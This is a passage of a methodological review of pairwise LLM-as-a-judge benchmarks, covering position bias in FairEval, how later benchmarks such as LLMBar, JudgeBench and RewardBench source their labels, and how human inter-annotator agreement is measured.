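Wang and colleagues sent the top 20% of items, 16 of 80, to people and kept the judge's averaged verdict on the rest. GPT-4's raw agreement rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, and its kappa from 0.37 to 0.56. Individual annotators averaged 71.7% agreement with the majority label and a kappa of 0.54, even though their own votes helped determine that label.

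The size of the saving depends on the comparison. Wang and colleagues put the total cost at $18.30 with ChatGPT as the judge, against $30 for one annotator labelling all 80 items. Paying three people $7.50 an hour to label 16 items accounts for $18 of the $18.30, leaving about 30 cents for ChatGPT.

That sum suggests that the human verdict on the 16 items was the majority vote of the same three annotators. If so, those items matched the reference automatically, and some of the improvement would have occurred whichever items the researchers chose. GPT-4 was already right on 50 of the 80 items, so replacing 16 verdicts at random would correct six mistakes on average and raise agreement to 70%. Actual agreement was 73.8%, or nine corrected mistakes, so choosing by entropy seems to have corrected about three more than random selection would.

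Entropy measures how much the judge's verdicts vary, so it can also miss items the judge gets wrong. If an answer wins all three times in one order and loses all three in the other, the entropy is 1, lower than the 1.459 in the example, even though the verdict depends entirely on the order. If the judge prefers a padded answer all six times, the entropy is 0 and no person reviews the item.

### One pair of models, three authors and 80 items

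The results for the remedies depend on human labels that cover only one pair of models, so they are less secure than the finding of position bias, which doesn't depend on the labels.

When a benchmark compares only one pair of models, a judge's preference for one model's style affects every item in the same direction. ChatGPT also judged its own answers, so a preference for its own writing could have affected its scores, although its preference for the answer shown second was clearly much stronger. The Alpaca comparison shows how much conflict rates can differ between pairs, but Wang and colleagues collected no human labels for it, so they couldn't check whether the remedies improve agreement with people when one model is much better than the other.

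The three annotators were AI researchers with a stake in the result, since they had designed the remedies that the labels were meant to test. Showing the answers in random order protects against a preference for the first or second position, but not against tastes the annotators shared. Typical chatbot users might have given less weight to detail, for example, or more to tone.

FairEval has only 80 questions, which limits how much its scores can show. Each question is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the 3.8 points that GPT-4 gained from averaging over both answer orders amount to about three questions, too few to rule out luck. Results by subject are even less reliable. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 did much better than ChatGPT on common sense, coding and math, but they divided the questions into nine categories of about nine each. *Wider and Deeper LLM Networks are Fairer LLM Evaluators*,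 by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), criticises benchmarks of this size for giving unstable results.

### How later researchers used the dataset

Within three months, other groups were using FairEval to test more elaborate judges. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had two copies of a model debate each item over two rounds, with each copy playing a different role, such as a critic or a member of the public. Compared with a single judge, the debate raised ChatGPT's raw agreement from 53.8% to 60.0% and its kappa from 0.27 to 0.33. GPT-4's agreement rose from 61.3% to 63.8% and its kappa from 0.36 to 0.40. When both copies of ChatGPT had the same role, the debate brought no real improvement.

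Zhang and colleagues gave the copies different criteria instead. ChatGPT first listed criteria for comparing the two answers, such as accuracy or coherence. A separate copy applied each criterion, and a second round of copies read all the first-round verdicts before giving their own. This method reached 61.9% accuracy against the human labels and a kappa of about 0.35, compared with the 58.7% and 0.31 that Wang and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT.

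These gains come from only a few items. The debate corrected a net five items with ChatGPT and two with GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues' improvement amounts to two or three items, but it is better supported because they found similar gains on two much larger datasets.

*PRD* (2023) kept FairEval's 80 questions but replaced its labels with human comparisons of answers from four models: GPT-4, ChatGPT, PaLM-2 and Vicuna-13B. Four models form six pairs, so this version doesn't depend on a single pair as FairEval does.

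Zeng and colleagues tested whether FairEval could distinguish good judges from bad ones. Weak and strong models got similar scores on it, and so did plain and improved prompts. The same judges' scores differed widely on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. They attribute the difference to subjective and noisy labels in FairEval and similar datasets. If better judges don't score higher on FairEval, it is of little use for choosing a judge, even if it is useful for studying position bias.

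### Whether the remedies still help

Later tests of explaining before scoring had conflicting results. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning first lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%, because GPT-4 often reasoned in favour of the superficially better answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested newer models and found that step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with LLMBar's labels from 74.0% to 87.0%, and none of the other four judges did worse with it. Reasoning probably helps only when the model reasons about the right things, which newer models may do more often.

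The benefit of using both orders depends on what happens when the two verdicts conflict. Soumik declared a tie, and all five judges scored 1.5 to 11.1 points lower on LLMBar. LLMBar has no ties, so every conflict counted as a mistake, even though one of the two verdicts had been right. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 read its two conflicting explanations and make a final choice, and its accuracy barely changed. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores, which also usually leaves a winner. Soumik also tested both orders combined with reasoning and a detailed list of criteria on a sample from MT-Bench, which includes ties. This combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's raw agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but made no clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

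Soumik also argues that position bias itself is now negligible. When both slots held the same text, none of the five judges favoured either slot by more than 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always picking the same slot. But identical answers are an easy case, because a judge can notice that they match and declare a tie. Norman and colleagues used real pairs from MT-Bench and measured how far the first slot's win rate was from one half. The bias was 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Soumik had also tested, and ranged from 0.002 to 0.192 across their 21 judges. Many newer judges have much less position bias than the two that Wang and colleagues tested, but the swap test is still worth running on each one, using answers close enough that their order could affect the verdict.

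## How do later benchmarks choose their questions, answer pairs and reference labels?

Three of FairEval's authors produced its labels by comparing two chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Most later benchmarks are larger and take their labels from one of four sources: older datasets, hired annotators, chatbot users, or a check that shows one response is right and the other wrong. The meaning of a high score depends on which source the benchmark uses.

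### Reusing labels from older datasets

The cheapest way to build a larger benchmark is to reuse existing labels. Zhang and colleagues, who thought FairEval was too small, did this in August 2023 for their own benchmark, LLMEval2. They sampled 2,553 entries from 15 datasets for training reward models, which predict how much people will like a response and are used to train chatbots. Each entry has a question, two responses and a record of which one people preferred. People preferred the first response in 1,050 entries and the second in 1,021, and found the two similar in 482.

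LLMEval2, the larger set, gave a firmer test of the two-round panel, in which copies of ChatGPT apply different criteria and the verdicts from both rounds are counted as votes. The panel reached a kappa of 0.34, compared with 0.28 for FairEval's method. Raw agreement rose by three percentage points, or about 77 items.

LLMEval2's weakness is that its labels come from 15 groups of annotators with different instructions, so "better" can mean less harmful in one dataset and more faithful to an article in another. Zeng and colleagues used pairs from LLMEval2 and AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, to build LLMBar. They found that often neither response was objectively better and the label only reflected an annotator's taste.

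Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RewardBench* that models can reach at most 60% to 70% accuracy on older preference datasets, because the annotators disagreed among themselves. When they tested reward models on four such datasets, none of the top 20 averaged more than 75.3%, although the best scored 97.3% on reasoning items with verified answers. A low score on labels reused from older datasets may therefore be due to the labels rather than the model.

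Pooling datasets can also distort kappa. Suppose one dataset's labels are half A and half B, while those in a second dataset of the same size are half ties, a quarter A and a quarter B. A judge guesses at random, but in each dataset's own proportions, perhaps because it can tell summaries from chats. On average it matches 50% of the labels in the first dataset and 37.5% in the second, and its kappa in each is 0. When the datasets are pooled, raw agreement is 43.8% and chance agreement is 34.4%, so kappa is 0.14. Calculating kappa separately for each dataset avoids the problem.

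### Hiring annotators

*PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), by a different group from FairEval's, uses newly commissioned labels. Its questions come from an existing test set with tasks from nearly a hundred apps and websites. Five open models of similar size, all trained on the same examples, wrote the responses. Three annotators from a specialist company labelled every pair, weighing conciseness, clarity and formality as well as correctness. The final 999 items comprise 422 wins for the first response, 472 for the second and 105 ties.

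PandaLM started with about 2,500 items. Wang, Yu and colleagues removed those on which the annotators diverged strongly, arguing that such items needed specialist or hard-to-find knowledge. On the rest, the annotators' average kappas were between 0.85 and 0.88. The filter made the labels cleaner, but it also produced some of that agreement. In an extreme case, if three people labelled items A or B by tossing coins, all three would agree on about a quarter of them, and anyone who kept only that quarter would report a kappa of 1. PandaLM's kappas describe only the 40% of items that were kept, which are probably the easier ones.

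For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and gave each question a follow-up. In one example, the user requests a blog post about Hawaii, then a new version in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot, to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, shared the judging. Each compared responses to at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes.

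The six models in MT-Bench form 15 pairs. With 80 questions and two turns, there are 2,400 possible comparisons, which received 1.25 votes each on average. An MT-Bench label therefore often rests on one person's opinion, while PandaLM has three opinions per label. But MT-Bench covers models of very different strengths and styles.

The follow-up questions also complicate the judge's prompt. When Zheng and colleagues put each turn in a separate prompt, GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier response an assistant was referring to. Showing GPT-4 both conversations in full and telling it to focus on the second question greatly reduced the problem.

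### Votes from chatbot users

Zheng and colleagues also launched Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors supply the questions. Two anonymous models answer each question, and the visitor votes for the better response. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month, and Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of those votes, from 2,114 internet addresses, to test judges.

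Users ask a wider variety of questions than any researcher could have written, and the voter knows better than any hired annotator what the question was for. But each conversation has only one voter, so there is no majority label and no way to measure agreement between users on the same pair. People also ask chatbots about things they don't know, so someone who asks when a treaty was signed may well vote for a fluent answer with the wrong year.

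### Making one response objectively better

The remaining benchmarks start from a difference that researchers can verify and build the pair around it.

LLMBar's only criterion is whether a response follows the instruction. Of its 419 pairs, 100 are existing pairs that Zeng and colleagues edited until one response was clearly better. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the worse response looks more attractive. For the largest adversarial group, 134 pairs, they looked for a question similar to the original but different enough to need another answer. A weak model answered the original question, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. The answer to the similar question is usually better written, but it doesn't answer the original question.

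They then had four ChatGPT-based judges assess each adversarial candidate in both orders, and dropped the candidate if most of its eight verdicts were right. They checked the surviving pairs by hand. Two of the researchers who had not worked on the items agreed with each other on 75 of 80.

*JudgeBench* goes further and does without human preferences altogether. It argues that on hard questions, people short of time may choose the longer or more plausible response. Its 350 pairs come from a procedure that works on any dataset with an answer key:

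1. Take difficult questions with known answers, such as college exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems.
2. Have GPT-4o answer each question several times.
3. Mark every response with a program, and again with GPT-4o-mini. Discard those on which the two disagree, because the cause is usually the format of the answer.
4. Keep the questions with at least one right and one wrong response, and pair a right one with a wrong one.

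Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so they have a similar style and a judge cannot prefer one as its own. The pairs are hard because GPT-4o itself did not answer these questions reliably. But they may be harder for GPT-4o than for other judges. *JudgeBench* therefore has a second set of 270 pairs written by Claude 3 models, according to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026).

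RewardBench combines several methods in 2,985 items. Lambert and colleagues paired a strong model's response with a weak model's, working code with buggy code, and a refusal with a harmful response. They also included all of LLMBar. In the 447 maths items, the better response is a reference solution written by a person and the worse one is a model's mistaken attempt, so a judge that prefers human-sounding solutions could do well without checking the maths. In *RM-Bench* (2024), the same model wrote both responses, which avoids this problem. It also includes versions of each response in different styles, so researchers can compare a plain correct response with an elaborate wrong one.

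In 2025 the group behind RewardBench replaced it with a harder set of 1,865 items. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the judge one right response and three wrong ones for most questions, and use a different check for each type of item:

| Type | Items | How the researchers know which response is right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently agree on which responses are accurate |
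| Precise instructions | 160 | A program tests a rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Maths | 183 | The most common answer among many attempts, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Written rules about when to refuse, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer an altered question, as in LLMBar |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers |

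The check for the letter u is more reliable than the factuality check. A program can test for the letter with certainty, but two language models can make the same factual error, and the researchers only spot-checked the factuality labels.

All of these benchmarks sacrifice some coverage of matters of taste. *JudgeBench* puts following the instruction first and correctness second, and it considers style only if two responses are equal on both. That order is reasonable, but for many requests, style is all that separates the responses. Two blog posts about Hawaii can both follow the instruction and contain no errors, and people will still prefer one of them. A judge that always chooses the longer of two correct responses could still score 100% on *JudgeBench*.

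It is also hard to keep taste out of the reference labels. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an item in which the task is to write a witty headline summarising a report that spinach increases intelligence. The response labelled better is "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?", and the other is "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" But a judge could reasonably choose the second, because it has a pun and states the finding, while the first turns the finding into a question.

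### How close should the two responses be?

Easy pairs raise a judge's agreement with people, just as they lower its conflict rate. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of MT-Bench votes when the two models were evenly matched and on nearly all of them when one model was much stronger. In *SABER-Math* (2026), which compares mathematics search results instead of chatbot responses, the judge agreed with people on 78.0% of 200 pairs, and on 86.3% of those that were further apart.

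Close pairs are more informative, but people disagree about them, so their preference labels are less reliable. Benchmark builders who rely on preferences have to accept noisy labels or discard close pairs, as PandaLM did. Labels based on correctness avoid this trade-off, because two solutions can look almost identical while only one has the right answer.

For *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal writing, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three intended levels of quality. A second model picked the document from the higher of two neighbouring levels in 67 to 69 of 100 comparisons. With other ways of creating the levels, this rate reached up to 90%, but the researchers kept the more ambiguous method so that the comparisons would not be trivial.

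Selecting pairs that a particular judge gets wrong also makes a benchmark harder, but it biases the benchmark against that judge. Zeng and colleagues filtered LLMBar's adversarial pairs with ChatGPT, and they warn that this makes the set harder for ChatGPT. They also note a possible bias in favor of GPT-4, which wrote the misleading response in 47 pairs and may be less easily misled by its own writing.

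### Ties, and what counts as a correct verdict

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LLMEval2 | 15 older datasets | 19% of items |
| PandaLM | Three hired annotators per item | 11% of items |
| MT-Bench | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Allowed |
| Chatbot Arena | One user per conversation | Allowed |
| LLMBar | A difference in following the instruction | None |
| JudgeBench | Answer keys and program tests | None |
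| RewardBench | Several kinds of verified difference | None |
| RewardBench 2 | A different check for each type of item | A separate set of 102 items |

Allowing ties is more realistic because two responses are often equally good, but it also makes scores depend on how readily a judge declares a tie. A judge that never declares one can match at most 81% of the labels in LLMEval2 and 89% in PandaLM, even if it always picks the better of two unequal responses.

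Even when the labels contain no ties, researchers must decide how to score a judge that changes its choice when the responses swap places. On LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues average a judge's accuracy over both orders. *JudgeBench* gives credit only if the judge picks the right response in both orders, or in one order with a tie in the other. A judge that always picks the first response would score 50% under the first rule and 0% under the second, while one that picks at random would average 50% and 25%. A score near 50% is therefore no better than guessing on LLMBar, but on *JudgeBench* it can mean that the judge reliably picks the right response on many items.

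Malik and colleagues treat handling ties as a separate skill. For the question "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. The score for this set also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If red gets 8 points, green 7 and a wrong answer 3, the gap is 4 and the spread is 1, so the model passes. With scores of 9, 5 and 4, the order is still correct, but the model fails this condition because the gap is 1 and the spread is 4.

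This works for models that score each response, but not for a judge that only names the best one. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests such judges, leaves out the ties and uses the other 1,763 items. Its average is therefore not comparable with one that includes all six types.

### Tasks and languages

A benchmark's average score depends on how its tasks are weighted. RewardBench's reasoning section has 984 items about code and 447 about maths, so Lambert and colleagues gave the maths items more weight to make the two subjects count equally. Malik and colleagues weight their six types equally, so one item about ties counts almost five times as much as one about focus. Neither choice is wrong, but both can change which of two judges ranks higher.

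Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench largely neglects safety. It also combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict, so a wrong verdict does not show which quality the judge misjudged. Recent benchmarks often specialise in one area, such as instruction following in *IF-RewardBench* or legal work in *JudgmentBench*.

Most of these datasets are in English. LLMEval2 contains some non-English questions, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as an English benchmark, and Zeng and colleagues removed those questions when they used it. Malik and colleagues list M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, among the specialised tests. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines whether pairwise judges are biased by language, which an English benchmark cannot show.

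### Leakage into training data

A judge that has seen an item and its label in training may recall the label instead of evaluating the answers. The risk is greatest with reused labels. The entries in LLMEval2 come from datasets built to train reward models, so a judge trained on the same datasets may have learned the labels directly. Reuse also means that a leak from one benchmark can affect others. LLMBar contains pairs adapted from LLMEval2, and RewardBench contains LLMBar. If LLMBar leaks into training data, so does 14% of RewardBench, and a good result on both is weaker confirmation than it appears.

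New questions are the best protection against contamination. *JudgeBench* takes its maths and reasoning questions from LiveBench, which releases new ones every month. About 70% of the questions in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished ones that people asked chatbots and agreed to share. Malik and colleagues also compared all their questions with 20 widely used tests of language models and made sure that none overlapped. Their main concern was that a developer might use the benchmark to choose a reward model, train a chatbot with it, and then test the chatbot on the same questions. The comparison prevents that, but a benchmark's items can still end up in training data once it is public.

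Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The change in format could explain much of this gap, even without leakage in the older set. If its mistakes are independent, a model that ranks the right response above any single wrong one 90% of the time will rank it above three wrong ones only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

Researchers can also overfit a judge to a benchmark by adjusting the prompt until the score improves. *Beyond Rubrics* guards against this by developing its judging instructions on 350 RewardBench items and testing them on the rest.

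### Comparing two responses or scoring one at a time

Every benchmark discussed here relies on the assumption that choosing between responses is a good way to judge them, but two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether it is.

For *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers assessed responses to 30 legal tasks. Claude had written each response after being told to make it excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as precision and depth of analysis. A lawyer compared the three responses in pairs on some tasks, and on others scored each one with a rubric, a list of points that experts had written for that task. Yang, Chen and colleagues then checked how well each method recovered the intended quality order.

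| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that match the intended order (chance is 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The difference is much larger in the second row because the correlation combines all the lawyers' judgements on a task. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each lawyer is right with probability 0.669, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Comparisons also did better than rubrics for all eight language models tested as judges.

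However, the response intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang, Chen and colleagues kept the excellent response and had Claude rewrite the weaker one so that the length gap was about the same size but reversed. If the excellent response had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons with the new versions, and the share that favoured the excellent response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

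A simple model separates the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q:

> before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703
>
> after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 0.133, and adding them gives Q = 0.070. About two thirds of the excellent responses' advantage was therefore associated with length. Without the length effect, they would have won 57.0% of the comparisons. That is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures come from different samples, and length may have affected the rubric scores too. L is not purely bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and stretching a weak response to a set length may make it worse.

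Jeong and colleagues tested language models as judges on two benchmarks. Each judge either compared two responses directly or scored them one at a time, and the response with the higher score won. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human labels.

| Judge | LLMBar (adversarial): single scores | LLMBar (adversarial): comparisons | MT-Bench: single scores | MT-Bench: comparisons |
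|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Pairwise comparison did worse on the adversarial pairs and better on ordinary ones. Jeong and colleagues argue that seeing two responses side by side draws a judge towards superficial differences. In 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts they examined, the judge's explanation correctly described the flaws of the response it then chose. The effect was two percentage points for GPT-4o, the strongest model, and 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may matter less for current judges.

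The MT-Bench half of the result is less convincing because the scoring differed. On LLMBar, Jeong and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability that the judge gave it, which produces fractional scores and hardly any ties. On MT-Bench they used the plain scores, so two decent responses can easily tie at 8. Zheng and colleagues had already found that ties greatly affect measured agreement. On first-turn MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time when it compared two answers and 60% when it scored each answer separately, but both figures were 85% when they excluded ties.

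The two studies can be reconciled if comparison makes raters more sensitive to any visible difference. That sensitivity would help in *JudgmentBench*, where length nearly always pointed to the better response, and hurt in the study by Zeng and colleagues, who built the adversarial pairs so that superficial cues pointed to the worse one. The lawyers' results after the change in length suggest that such cues can mislead people as well as language models. A pairwise benchmark is therefore more trustworthy if the better response is the longer one in only about half of its items.

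Jeong and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the judge analyses each response separately and only then compares them. This method raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68% to 78%, as high as with single scores, but lowered its accuracy on MT-Bench from 67% to 64%. With GPT-4o, accuracy hardly changed on either benchmark.

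## How are human labels collected, and how well do people agree?

The people whose votes make up a majority label often disagree. On MT-Bench, two people gave the same verdict about two thirds of the time when ties were included, and about four fifths of the time when ties were excluded. A judge's agreement with people therefore means little unless we also know how often people agree with each other, and the two figures are comparable only if researchers calculate them in the same way.

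### From two responses to one label

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) followed most steps of a careful protocol. Thirty models answered questions in ten Indian languages, and people compared 21,690 pairs of responses.

The annotators were native speakers who worked for Karya, a data company that recruits across India, especially in rural and marginalised communities. One Telugu question is about why a girl's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. Native speakers are a good choice for such questions because someone who speaks the language but doesn't know the custom might not notice a wrong answer.

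Annotators also need written criteria. Watts and colleagues gave people and the judge, GPT-4, the same criteria and similar instructions. Without shared criteria, a judge might disagree with people only because it was following different rules.

A pilot shows whether the instructions work. Watts and colleagues revised their guidelines and training after running one. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, ran a stricter pilot for a benchmark in which people score answers against a reference answer. Reviewers checked all 350 pilot tasks, and annotators had to reach 80% accuracy before starting the real items. A pass mark raises agreement by keeping out careless annotators, but it can also raise agreement by keeping out careful ones who disagree with the reviewers.

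In the main round of *PARIKSHA*, a smartphone app hid the models' names so that their reputations could not influence the votes. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that language-model judges' choices changed considerably when real model names replaced neutral labels such as "System Star".

Each model's responses also appeared first and second equally often, but position bias can still decide the label for a single item. If three annotators see a close pair in the same order and all lean slightly towards the first response, that response gets the majority label. Showing the pair to different annotators in different orders reduces that risk.

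Every pair received three votes. If ties are not allowed and each annotator independently picks the better response 80% of the time, the majority of three votes is right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of five 94.2%. Extra votes help less when annotators make the same mistakes, for example because a false claim sounds plausible to all of them. They also take a lot of time. At about five minutes per vote, the comparisons took roughly 5,400 hours.

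Annotators could choose either response or call a tie if the two were equally good or equally bad. They also recorded a spoken reason for each choice, which can help researchers tell a considered disagreement from a mistake. Instructions about ties affect agreement too. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues told annotators to use the tie button sparingly and let them skip up to five questions when unsure. Skipping probably raised agreement, since people were more likely to skip hard questions.

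The last step is to combine the votes. If the three annotators all chose different options, Watts and colleagues recorded a tie. This favours neither model, but it gives the same label to pairs that people found equally good and pairs they could not agree on. The alternative is adjudication, where another annotator, usually a more experienced one, decides the disputed item. That works well for factual disputes, such as whether a law cited in a response exists, but on matters of taste it only replaces three opinions with one. Researchers need to keep the original votes in either case, because they cannot calculate agreement between annotators from the final labels.

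When an annotator's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues took the unusual step of showing the annotator GPT-4's explanation. Annotators considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people make better judgements. But the annotators saw no argument for their own choice, so they may simply have been persuaded by a fluent explanation. A changed vote is also no longer independent of the judge, so only the original vote should count towards agreement.

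### Do people favour a slot or a longer response?

If people share a judge's biases, the judge can agree with them because of those biases rather than the quality of the responses. Koo and colleagues tested crowd workers for four biases, using 750 response pairs for each bias, and compared the workers with Vicuna-13B.

| Choice | People | Vicuna-13B | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same slot in both orders | 20% | 32% | about 24% |
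| The longer response | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| The response that most people supposedly prefer | 47% | 81% | 25% |
| The response from a system described with an irrelevant detail | 35% | 78% | 25% |

The evidence of order and length bias in people is weak. Someone guessing at random would pick the first response in both orders about a quarter of the time, so the 20% may reflect inconsistency instead of a preference for one position. The evidence for the other two biases is stronger. An invented statistic about what others preferred influenced people, as did remarks such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples", though both influenced Vicuna much more. The effect of the invented statistic is a good reason to keep annotators from seeing each other's votes.

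Watts and colleagues found hardly any position bias. They repeated about a tenth of their comparisons with the two answers in swapped order, and on average more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, both for people and for GPT-4. But they paired every model with every other, from GPT-4o to the much weaker Llama-2 7B, so many of the pairs were probably easy to judge. People's position bias may show mainly on close pairs, as GPT-4's did in FairEval.

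Longer responses won more often in *PARIKSHA*, and people favored them slightly more than GPT-4 did. This does not prove bias, because the longer responses may have been better. JudgmentBench provides stronger evidence of bias, since the lawyers' preferences shifted when researchers reversed which response was longer.

People and GPT-4 differed more on when to call a tie. When both responses contained made-up facts, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people.

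### Agreement on MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They report agreement separately for MT-Bench's two turns.

| Raters | First turn, with ties | First turn, without ties | Second turn, with ties | Second turn, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
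| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| A person and the human majority | 81% | 90% | 83% | 91% |

The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is based on two agreement rates: 85% between GPT-4 and people, and 81% between people. A judge agrees with people more often than they agree with each other whenever it makes fewer random mistakes than they do. For example, if people pick the better response 89.4% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two people agree on 81% of items. A judge that is right 94.5% of the time agrees with a person on 85%.

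A judge could also reach 85% agreement by making the same mistakes as people, without being more accurate than they are. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Excluding ties also hides GPT-4's position bias, because Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers were swapped. With ties included, GPT-4's lead over people shrinks to three points on the first turn, and it trails by one point on the second. Even these figures may overstate GPT-4's agreement with people, because an inconsistent verdict counts as a match whenever the person also declared a tie.

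The bottom row is an upper limit, because no judge can match individual votes more often than one that always gives the majority label. GPT-4 reaches 85%, and the maximum is about 90%. That maximum is not an estimate of how well a typical person does, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

Chance-corrected agreement among people varies widely between datasets. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports a raw agreement of 66% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 for three experts on 120 MT-Bench comparisons. In *PARIKSHA*, Fleiss' kappa was 0.54. PandaLM's kappas of 0.85 to 0.88 are much higher, but they exclude the items on which annotators disagreed most.

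Agreement can also be close to zero. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 for MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. Alpha was 0.12 for preferences between generated images and 0.01 for preferences on synthetic speech.

Human agreement also helps to explain why a judge does worse on some questions. In *PARIKSHA*, GPT-4's kappa with people was 0.55 on questions about health and finance and 0.44 on questions about local culture. People also agreed less with each other on the cultural questions, with agreement falling from 0.57 to 0.50. GPT-4's kappa fell further than that, so it probably also lacked some cultural knowledge.

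### Why FairEval's human baseline is too high

Wang and colleagues compared each of FairEval's three annotators with the majority label. The annotators matched it on 55, 61 and 56 of the 80 items, for an average of 71.7% and a kappa of 0.54. GPT-4's best score without human help was 62.5%, about nine points below the annotators' average. This comparison favors the annotators because their own votes determined the majority label.

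Coin tosses show how much this matters. If three people label every item A or B at random, all three agree on a quarter of the items, and two outvote the third on the rest. Each person therefore matches the majority 75% of the time:

> 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75

Suppose three people label each pair by tossing a coin instead of reading the responses. Each person matches the majority label 75% of the time, because their own vote counts toward it. Chance agreement is 50%, so each person's kappa with the majority is 0.5. A judge that also tosses a coin, but whose vote isn't counted in the majority, matches it 50% of the time and has a kappa of 0.

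The published totals also allow a rough estimate of how often FairEval's annotators agreed with each other. Assume first that at least two of them agreed on every item. A unanimous item gives three matches with the majority, and a two-to-one item gives two. If u is the number of unanimous items:

> 3u + 2 × (80 − u) = 55 + 61 + 56 = 172
>
> u = 12

Only 12 items were unanimous under this assumption. Three annotators form three pairs. All three pairs agree on a unanimous item, but only one does on a two-to-one item, so two annotators agreed on about 43% of items:

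> (12 × 1 + 68 × 1/3) / 80 = 0.43

Three-way splits would raise both figures. Suppose that on ten items one annotator chose "win", one "tie" and one "lose", and the label became "tie". Only one annotator would match the label on each of those items, so 22 other items must have been unanimous to reach the same total of 172 matches. Agreement between two annotators would be 47.5%.

The estimate changes the comparison with GPT-4, which matched the majority on 50 items. If there were no three-way splits, GPT-4 would have agreed with an individual annotator on between 42% and 59% of items, depending on which 50 items those were. Two annotators agreed on 43%, so GPT-4 may have agreed with the annotators at least as often as they agreed with each other, despite the apparent gap of nine points.

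A fair comparison between the judge and an annotator scores both against the other annotators' votes. Suppose three annotators vote A, A and B on an item, and the judge answers A.

| Annotator left out | Remaining votes | Annotator's agreement | Judge's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, who voted A | A, B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second, who voted A | A, B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third, who voted B | A, A | 0.00 | 1.00 |
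| Average | | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The judge scores higher on this item because it agreed with the majority. It would have scored 0.33 if it had answered B. Over many items, a judge that answered just like another annotator would get the same average score as the annotators.

A comparison can also make the model judge look better than it is. In *PARIKSHA*, GPT-4's overall kappa with human annotators was 0.49, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.54. But Watts and colleagues appear to have compared GPT-4 with the annotators' combined verdict, which is less noisy than a single vote. If so, the real gap is larger than 0.05.

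### What "93% agreement" meant

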